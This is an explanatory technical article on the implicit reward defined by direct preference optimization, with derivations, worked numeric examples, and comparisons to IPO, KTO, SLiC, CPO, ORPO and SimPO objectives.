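# Implicit Reward Models from Direct Preference Optimization and How They Generalize

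## Preference data, reward models and direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first versions of ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to score responses, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. DPO adjusts the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model. The trained language model can also be used to score responses. Its score for a response, called the implicit reward, is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the trained model gives the response to the probability the starting model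 gave it. Since 2023, researchers have studied how often the implicit reward picks the better response, especially on prompts and responses unlike those in the training data.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiply the probabilities of a response's tokens, in order, and the product is the probability of the whole response. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

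log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, yₜ is the t-th token of y, and π is the language model. The symbol π comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In preference training, "policy" usually means the language model.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then "capital" 0.8, "is" 0.9, and for the next token "Canberra" 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. If the full stop and the end of the response are certain, "The capital is Canberra." has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.252, and "The capital is Sydney." has 0.072. Everyone works with log probabilities because real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and at a typical 0.8 per token, a 500-token answer has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸.

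A model pretrained on web text continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on example prompts x and good responses y. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes SFT as increasing the sum of log π(y | x) over the examples, which is equivalent to minimizing the usual next-token prediction loss. One copy of the SFT model becomes the policy, which preference training will change. A second copy stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref.

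Sometimes the natural reference model, the one that generated the responses, is unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to train on a public set of dialogues whose responses came from a large model that only its developer could run. As a substitute, they fine-tuned an open model, Pythia-2.8B, on only the preferred responses, so that it would at least assign higher probability to the text in the dataset.

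### Preference pairs and explicit reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For the question above, "The capital is Canberra." would be the chosen response and "The capital is Sydney." the rejected one. Most pairs are less clear-cut. The dialogue set just mentioned, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two possible replies and a label showing which one a person preferred. For another standard set, people compared summaries of Reddit posts. Developers also create pairs without human judges, for instance by taking the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker related model. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its open model Olmo 3. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* attributes this choice to the intuition that a model learns more from the gap between the two responses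 than from the quality of the better one.

To turn choices into scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

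P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and preference pairs cannot determine that amount. The model also treats disagreement between two labellers as chance and cannot represent the possibility that they want different things.

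An explicit reward model is a neural network fitted to this formula. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model and add one linear layer on top, which turns the network's final internal state into a single number. They then minimize, averaged over the training pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence on training.

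### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It can be estimated by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging the log of how many times more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are unlikely under the reference. Rafailov and colleagues ran RLHF with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 in one experiment. A typical response is about 20 times as probable under the policy as under the reference at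 a divergence of 3, and about 160,000 times as probable at 12.

RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy will find odd responses that score well by mistake, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the reference but limits how far it can go to increase reward. For each response, RLHF subtracts β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and DPO treats this same quantity as a reward.

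Developers cannot maximize this objective by simply differentiating the reward with respect to the policy's weights, because text consists of discrete tokens. They usually use a reinforcement learning algorithm instead, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, PPO adjusts the policy's weights slightly, and the cycle repeats. This procedure requires running several large models at once and is often unstable.

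### What DPO removed, and who still uses it

DPO does away with the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning loop and the sampling of new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy under the RLHF objective determines the reward, up to a term that cancels in every Bradley-Terry comparison. The reward model's loss can therefore be written in terms of the policy and minimized directly on the preference pairs. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, their DPO policy beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Timing helped DPO as much as these scores did. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo at the Allen Institute until 2026, recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned open models had only been through SFT. DPO's loss fits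 in four lines of code. By that autumn people had found data and settings that worked, and open chat models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 followed.

By late 2024, the usual open post-training recipe was SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Recipes have since diverged. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (summer 2026), Timbers says DPO disappeared from the leading recipes with DeepSeek's R1, the January 2025 reasoning model that made large-scale reinforcement learning central. Frontier developers now mostly incorporate preferences through the reward during reinforcement learning. Some smaller projects also skip DPO; for example, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT and a short stretch of reinforcement learning.

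Fully open projects have kept DPO longer. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, has a DPO stage, and so does the Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), where DPO comes after reinforcement learning and before a final round of alignment training. *WildTrace* (2026) still listed DPO among the three typical stages of post-training in October 2026. Lambert guesses that DPO helps most when a developer has built the SFT data from other companies' models, because this leaves flaws that a preference stage can fix, and that a more refined pipeline has fewer such flaws. Timbers suspects that fashion has also played a part, since few teams have published a careful comparison with and without the stage.

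A third group uses an altered version of DPO. *Ministral 3* (2026) and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) both describe online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses to compare, so it always trains on text it would actually produce. Ministral 3 also uses a reward model to score those responses, which restores both the sampling and the separate scorer that DPO removed in 2023.

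### Reward accuracy and why it matters

Researchers usually evaluate a reward, explicit or implicit, by its reward accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, which uses this measure. Guessing gives 50% on average. Several RewardBench subsets have about 100 pairs, and at that size guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 57% is weak evidence that the reward does better than guessing.

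The highest achievable accuracy also varies between test sets. On older test sets of human preferences, people disagree so often that no scorer can be expected to exceed 60 to 70%. A result of 65% may be close to the best possible on such data but poor on pairs that compare a working program with a buggy one. Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference in reward, so a difference of 0.01 counts the same as a difference of 10. The value of β therefore doesn't affect the measured accuracy of a finished policy, because multiplying every implicit reward by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. β affects accuracy only during training, by changing the policy that results.

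Computing an implicit reward requires both the policy and its reference model, but many developers publish only the final model. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines six open-weight base models, three of which (OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5) come with checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, including DPO. Anyone can use such checkpoints to check what the preference stage did.

That is one reason the accuracy of the implicit reward matters. It measures how much training raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the reference. If it scores the buggy program above the working one, the policy has learned something other than programming skill from its preference pairs, perhaps a liking for length or for a confident tone. Reading the policy's own answers might reveal the same fault, but only in the answers it happens to write, whereas the implicit reward can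 score responses from any source.

The other reason is practical. RLHF can use unlabelled prompts because the reward model scores the policy's responses, whereas DPO in its original form learns only from a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a DPO policy could label further prompts itself by writing two responses, scoring both with the implicit reward and training on the higher-scoring one as chosen. They left that open, along with the wider question of how DPO generalizes compared with learning from an explicit reward. In their one test on unfamiliar input, they gave news articles to the policies trained on Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. The test didn't measure how well the policies score responses. A year later Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models used as scorers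 generalized badly to the established preference test sets, so a model that labels its own training data with such a scorer will train on the scorer's mistakes.

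## The reward that a DPO-trained policy defines

The implicit reward comes from the derivation of DPO. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which gives the optimal policy for any known reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution to give the reward for which a given policy is optimal.

### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt x and suppose that every possible response y has a known reward r(x, y). The average reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own responses, so the RLHF objective for this prompt fits into one expression:

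E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y sampled from π

A policy that always gave the highest-reward response would do best on the first term, but it might pay heavily on the second. The best policy overall takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(r/β), and divides by whatever number makes the results sum to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

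Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Z(x), the normalizer, is a sum over every response the reference model could give. To check that π* is the best policy, solve its formula for r and put the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Z(x) does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective on that prompt reaches its maximum, β log Z(x), at π = π*. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), a paper on training models with several automatic checks at once, gives the proof in this form. The proof requires the reference model to give every response nonzero probability and the sum Z(x) to be finite.

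Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is infeasible to compute for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ responses of just ten tokens. But the second term is the same for every response to a given prompt.

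### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Best policy's probability | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Implicit reward | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 |

The third row sums to 2.15, which is Z(x), and dividing by it gives the fourth row. The last row is the log of the fourth row divided by the first. Each implicit reward equals the true reward minus 0.77, the log of 2.15, so the differences between responses are exactly the same under both rewards.

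The implicit reward correctly ranks C first, but the policy gives B the highest probability because the reference model gave C a low probability and the policy only partly overcomes that. C began with a sixth of A's probability, and multiplying it by exp(2), about 7.4, puts it just ahead of A but still behind B.

The highest value the objective can reach is also 0.77. The best policy earns an average reward of 1.064 and diverges from the reference by 0.297, for a net of 0.767. The reference model earns 0.5 with no divergence. A policy that always answered C would earn 2 but diverge by 2.30, for a net of −0.30.

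The best policy depends on β. With β = 2 the probabilities are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, so A is the most probable response. With β = 0.5 they are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, so C is the most probable. Multiplying each policy's log-ratios by its β gives the true rewards minus a constant, which is 0.62 for β = 2 and 1.06 for β = 0.5.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

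P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

So far π* has been the best policy for a reward that already exists. DPO applies the formula when nobody knows the reward. It puts the model in training, π_θ, in place of π*, where θ stands for the model's weights. It treats r_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the reward, and adjusts θ until these rewards fit the preference pairs as well as possible:

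loss = −log σ( r_θ(x, chosen) − r_θ(x, rejected) )

An explicit reward model minimizes the same loss and differs only in how it computes the score, using an added output layer instead of the probabilities of two language models. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published returns the implicit rewards of both responses along with the loss. A response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward splits into one term per token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes using these terms as token-level rewards.

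*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, regroups the four log probabilities in the loss. The quantity inside σ is then β times the difference between the policy's log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one and the reference model's log-odds. If the reference model already makes the chosen response ten times as probable as the rejected one, a policy that keeps the same ratio has a loss of 0.69 on the pair, the same as if it gave each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Every pair starts at this loss because the policy and the reference model are identical before the first update, so every implicit reward is zero.

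The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which an update moves the weights:

∇loss = −β · w · [ ∇ log π_θ(chosen | x) − ∇ log π_θ(rejected | x) ]

w = σ( r_θ(x, rejected) − r_θ(x, chosen) )

Each update raises the chosen response's log probability and lowers the rejected one's. The weight w is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that a person would prefer the rejected response. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues reported that without this weight, the same updates can make the language model degenerate.

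The weight also lets training converge when labels disagree. In the three-response example, people prefer C to A 88% of the time and A to C the other 12%. At the best policy, each pair with C chosen has a weight of 0.12 and each pair with A chosen has a weight of 0.88. Because the pairs with the larger weight are proportionally rarer, the gradients from the two groups cancel and the policy stops changing. If every label in the dataset favoured C, the gap could grow without limit, which is one of several ways real DPO training departs from the exact RLHF solution.

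An implicit reward adds up small changes in the probabilities of hundreds of tokens, so it can be large even when no single token's probability differs much between the two models. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 in most of their runs. At that value, a reward difference of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios. Over a 400-token response, that averages 0.05 per token, or a change of about 5% in each token's probability.

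Lambert points out that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. Suppose training lowers the chosen response's log probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 20. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.0, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20. In Lambert's example, a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, the gap between the rewards widened while the chosen response's log probability declined. The lost probability goes to unlabelled responses outside the pair, raising their implicit rewards.

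### Any two models define a reward

The formula for the implicit reward works with any two models that assign probabilities to the same response, as long as the reference model's probability is not zero. Neither model has to be trained on preferences. If a model is fine-tuned on Shakespeare's plays and the original model is the reference, β times the log-ratio of their probabilities is a reward for sounding like Shakespeare. Similarly, an SFT model with its pretrained parent as the reference defines a reward for resembling the example answers it was trained on.

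The implicit reward therefore depends on the reference model as much as on the policy. If the best policy from the example, with probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, is paired with a reference model that gives every response a probability of one third, the implicit rewards become −0.18, 0.13 and 0.03, and B ranks first instead of C. With a uniform reference, the implicit reward ranks responses by the policy's own probability. Evaluators end up using this ranking when a developer has not published the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the missing reference probability to 1 for every response, which leaves only the policy's probability.

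Even when every earlier checkpoint is available, someone has to choose which one to use as the reference model. The log-ratio of a DPO policy to the pretrained model equals its log-ratio to the SFT model plus the SFT model's log-ratio to the pretrained model. Scoring against the pretrained model therefore mixes what the policy learned from preferences with what it learned from example answers.

Methods that train in several rounds compute the implicit reward against different reference models. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores responses with the latest policy against the policy from the previous round. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) computes the reward against the original base model, such as Mistral-7B, although standard DPO in the same rounds uses the previous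 policy as its reference. Because the two references can conflict, the method chooses one for the DPO loss separately for each pair, using whichever model gives the larger ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

The same dependence appears outside language models. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, and one version measures that behaviour against a reference policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) replaced a uniform reference with one that depends on the current state, which improved performance on some simulated control tasks and worsened it on others. The paper adds that demonstrations alone are generally not enough to separate an unknown reference policy from the reward, so two people who assume different references can infer different rewards from the same behaviour.

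### Scores across prompts, and the scale set by β

The dropped constant β log Z(x) cancels only between responses to the same prompt. If every response to a second prompt has a true reward of 5, the best policy for that prompt equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0. On the first prompt, response B has a true reward of 1 and an implicit reward of 0.23. Comparing implicit rewards would therefore rank B above responses whose true reward is 4 points higher. For the same reason, a high implicit reward cannot show that a policy handles one prompt better than another, and the theory does not justify a single cut-off for acceptable answers across prompts.

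Explicit reward models leave the constant for each prompt undetermined, but the implicit reward fixes it. Because the policy's probabilities sum to 1, the average of exp(r_θ/β) over the reference model's responses must equal 1 for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this constraint to pick one reward from each family of rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt.

For a finished policy, changing β doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the predicted strength of preference. If the example's policy is scored with β = 0.1 instead of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers C to A falls from 88% to 55%, though C still ranks first. During training, multiplying a reward by some number has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by that number, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Two reward models can therefore rank every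 pair the same way and still produce different policies.

### Why a policy is always optimal for its own reward

Put a policy's implicit reward back into the RLHF objective, with the same β and the same reference model, and the best policy is the one it came from. Chen and colleagues use this fact to justify calling a DPO-trained model a reward model, and Lamparth and colleagues state it as a lemma. The proof takes one line. Let π be the policy, and q any other policy that tries to earn the reward β log(π/π_ref). The objective for q is

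E[ β log( π / π_ref ) − β log( q / π_ref ) ] = −β · KL( q ‖ π ), with responses sampled from q

The reference probabilities cancel, and the largest possible value, zero, occurs when q = π.

The proof doesn't rely on preference data, a training procedure or any fact about people, so the result isn't evidence that DPO found the right reward. The result also holds for the model fine-tuned on Shakespeare and for a model with random weights, provided the reference model gives their responses nonzero probability.

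A DPO-trained policy would still be optimal for its own implicit reward if someone had swapped the chosen and rejected labels throughout the dataset. In the three-response example, DPO would then fit rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the best policy would give them probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. That policy is exactly optimal for these rewards, even though they rank every pair the wrong way round.

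*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* makes the related point that the implicit reward changes with every weight update during training, so at each moment the policy is optimal only for the current implicit reward. The identity does not mean that the policy is maximizing a fixed external reward.

Because of the guarantee in the proof, a policy's own responses have a positive implicit reward on average, equal to β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The reference model's responses have a negative average. In the example, the averages are 0.30 and −0.27. The signs are the same for every policy that differs from its reference, including the one trained on swapped labels, so a higher average reward for the policy's own responses is not evidence that it improved on the reference model.

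*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proved a more general form of this result, for decisions made over many steps, before DPO existed. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any assignment of values to the states, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with those values. Since the values can be chosen freely, the policy alone cannot determine the reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the full set of compatible rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that when there is only one step, as when a whole response counts as a single action, the policy determines the reward up to a constant per prompt. This reward explains the policy, but whether it also explains people's choices depends on how well the DPO loss fits the data.

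Conversely, Rafailov and colleagues proved that for any reward, there is a policy whose implicit reward predicts exactly the same preferences. Their proof allows the policy to be any probability distribution over responses, but a real network has a limited number of weights and cannot represent every distribution.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example where this matters. There are three responses, D, E and F, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy has a single weight θ and assigns probabilities in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes D more probable and E less probable, while F always stays between them. Suppose almost all the preference pairs compare D with F. People usually prefer D to F, so DPO raises θ, and E, the best response, becomes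 the least probable.

The proof assumes a large β, but the arithmetic is simpler at β = 1. DPO matches the true gap of 1 between D and F by setting θ to 1, and the implicit reward then places E one point below F, although its true reward is two points higher. The average true reward of the policy's answers falls from 2 to 1.85. Collecting equal numbers of all three comparisons moves θ below zero and ranks E first, but it also ranks F above D. No value of θ gives the true order of E, D, F, even though the labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

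## The rewards defined by IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and related objectives

Researchers looked for alternatives to DPO because its training needs the reference model as well as the policy, and because its loss keeps pushing the implicit rewards of two responses further apart when every label favours the same one. Most of the alternatives date from 2023 and 2024. They all train the policy directly on human judgements, and each contains a score that training raises for good responses and lowers for bad ones. These scores can rank the same pair of responses differently, even when computed from the same policy and reference model.

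Suppose a chosen response has 100 tokens, with a log probability of −120 under the policy and −125 under the reference model. The rejected response has 50 tokens, with log probabilities of −50 and −52. The log-ratios are 5 and 2, so training has made the chosen response about 148 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 7 times. With β = 0.1, the DPO implicit rewards are 0.5 and 0.2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen response is 57%, and the loss is 0.55. The rejected response is still far more probable under both models, because it is shorter and its tokens are more probable on average.

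### IPO and the bounded gap

Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps DPO's log-ratio but changes how the loss depends on the difference in log-ratio between the two responses. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace DPO's problem with unanimous labels to the Bradley-Terry model, which can match such labels only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large β is. Small samples can cause the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people would pick a response, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time.

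IPO's reward can't become infinite. It is the response's win rate, w(x, y), the probability that a person prefers it to another response drawn from the same source as the dataset. The policy maximizes its average win rate minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model, with τ in the role of β. The best policy has the same form as before:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( w(x, y) / τ )

So τ times the log-ratio equals the response's win rate minus a constant for the prompt. The loss fits this without estimating win rates separately:

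loss = ( log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected) − 1/(2τ) )²

With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The example's gap is 3, so the loss is 4 and the update widens the gap. At a gap of 7 the loss would also be 4, but the update would narrow the gap, whereas DPO would keep widening it. If only 80% of the labels on this pair favoured the chosen response, IPO's best gap would be exactly 3, while DPO with β = 0.1 would settle at 13.9. *iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses a squared loss like IPO's, but sets the target by converting the measured share of annotators who prefer each response into a Bradley-Terry reward difference. For an 80% share and β = 0.1, the target is 13.9, the same as DPO's gap.

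Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on problems with a few responses and no language model. With two responses, a uniform reference model and unanimous labels, the best DPO policy always gives the preferred response, while the best IPO policy gives it 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. With three responses and one label for each pair, DPO converged to always giving the overall winner at every τ they tried, but IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large.

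If each pair has only one label, the bounded target is the same whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better. The score can recover the size of the difference only when responses appear in many comparisons, but most responses in language model data appear in one. The derivation also assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from the same source. Pairs that compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, as in Olmo 3, break that assumption, so the score no longer estimates a win rate.

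The IPO loss also does not determine the reward of a response that never appears in the data. Suppose the reference model gives each of three responses a probability of 1/3, the first always beats the second, the third is never compared, and τ is 0.5. Any policy that makes the first response e times as probable as the second minimizes the loss. The probabilities 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33 do this and rank the first response above the third, while 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9 also do this but rank the third highest. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that both IPO and DPO control the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability drifts from the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) counts the squared loss as real regularization because it keeps the ratios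 between paired responses near the reference model's. Both points are correct, but the loss constrains only the ratios that the dataset covers.

With unlimited data, IPO and DPO should rank responses identically, because both sort them by win rate. DPO does so because its best fit makes each response's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report one example that seems to contradict this. Of four responses, one beats each rival 75% of the time, and another beats one rival 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. IPO ranked the former first, and DPO ranked the latter first. An exact DPO fit would agree with IPO, because the former's overall win rate is 69% and the latter's is 50%. The disagreement therefore probably came from sampling or incomplete training. Differences in accuracy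 between IPO and DPO should likewise come from limited data, limited networks or unfinished training.

### KTO and unpaired labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Each training example is one response with a label of good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its form from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. KTO uses the log-ratio as the outcome and a number z₀ as the reference point:

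loss for a good response = λ_good · [ 1 − σ( β · (log-ratio − z₀) ) ]

loss for a bad response = λ_bad · [ 1 − σ( β · (z₀ − log-ratio) ) ]

The weights λ let a developer compensate when one kind of label is much more common than the other. In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on that prompt, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A response's score then measures how much training has raised its probability compared with a typical response from the policy.

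If z₀ is 3 in the example, the chosen response is 2 above it and the rejected one is 1 below. With β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, the losses are 0.45 and 0.48. Each loss involves only one of the responses, so the two could come from different prompts. Since z₀ is the same for both responses to a prompt, KTO's score ranks them in the same order as DPO's.

KTO does compare scores across prompts, though, because it trains every example against z₀, a reference point shared across a small batch. Sampling from the policy to measure the divergence on each prompt would be slow, so KTO instead estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt in the batch with a response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. As a result, adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt, which has no effect in DPO, changes the value KTO assigns to those responses.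 Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this and offer it as one reason why KTO and DPO might behave differently. Removing the reference point lowered a KTO-trained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

KTO also gives little weight to extreme examples, whereas DPO gives its largest weight to badly misranked pairs. With β = 0.1, a bad response whose log-ratio is 60 above z₀ has about 1% of the influence on KTO of one at z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this protects KTO from mislabelled data, and acknowledge that it could also make KTO ignore difficult but correct examples.

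KTO's loss, unlike DPO's, does not fit a graded reward. Suppose 60% of labels call a response good, and both weights are 1. The expected loss is 0.6 − 0.2 · σ( β · (log-ratio − z₀) ), which keeps falling as the log-ratio rises. If 90% of labels call the response good, the loss pushes the log-ratio in the same direction, but more strongly. With unlimited training, the score would indicate only whether more or less than 50% of labels call a response good. In practice, the gradient shrinks and the number of updates is limited, so training stops long before that.

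### SLiC, CPO and ORPO

Removing the reference model altogether leaves the policy's own probability as the score. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which predates DPO, requires the chosen response's log probability to exceed the rejected one's by some margin δ:

loss = max( 0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected) ) − λ · log π(chosen)

The last term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) has the same SFT term but replaces the first term with the DPO loss without its reference probabilities. On the example pair, SLiC's first term is 71 with δ = 1, and CPO's is 7.0 with β = 0.1. Both scores favour the rejected response by 70 units of log probability. Training has to overcome that whole difference, even though the reference model already favoured the rejected response by 73.

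Much of the difference comes from length, because each extra token lowers a response's log probability. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) note in *SimPO* that a loss on summed log probabilities pushes the policy to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the chosen response is the longer one. R-DPO, another variant they tested, instead keeps the reference model and adds α times the length difference to the implicit reward gap inside σ. At α = 0.01, the example's 50 extra tokens raise the predicted chance of preferring the chosen response from 57% to 69%, leaving less for the implicit reward to explain.

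Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) replaces the separate SFT and preference stages with one. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and tracked the rejected responses too. Both became more probable, and rejected responses sometimes ended up more probable than chosen ones. They concluded that SFT needed a penalty on the rejected style. ORPO's penalty uses p, the exponential of the average log probability per token:

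log-odds(y) = log( p(y) / (1 − p(y)) )

loss = −log p(chosen) − λ · log σ( log-odds(chosen) − log-odds(rejected) )

In the example, p is 0.30 for the chosen response and 0.37 for the rejected one. The log-odds are −0.84 and −0.54, so the rejected response has the higher ORPO score. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with λ = 0.1, which gives this pair a loss of 1.29, of which 1.2 comes from the SFT term. ORPO is therefore mostly fine-tuning on chosen responses, with a small correction. *RainbowPO* (2024) likewise groups ORPO with CPO as methods that have no reference model and rely on an SFT loss.

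Hong and colleagues describe the odds as how many times more likely the model is to generate a response than not. This isn't literally true, because p is an average per token. The chosen response has probability e⁻¹²⁰, so its true odds are also about e⁻¹²⁰. Log-odds always increase with p, so for a given policy ORPO's score ranks responses exactly as their average log probability per token does.

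### SimPO

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses that average directly. Meng and colleagues wanted training to optimize the quantity that governs generation, where no reference model is involved, and they added a target margin γ:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the example's rewards are −2.4 and −2.0, and the loss is 1.62. The margin γ affects only training, not the score of a single response. Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%.

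SimPO reverses the ranking in the example because it has no reference model to correct for the rejected response already being more probable per token, with an average log-probability of −1.04 against −1.25 for the chosen response. Length normalization does not cause the reversal, since dividing the log-ratios by length gives 0.05 for the chosen response and 0.04 for the rejected one. SimPO's score mixes what the policy learned from preferences with the probabilities it already had after pretraining and SFT. Some later work scales the reference term instead of dropping it.

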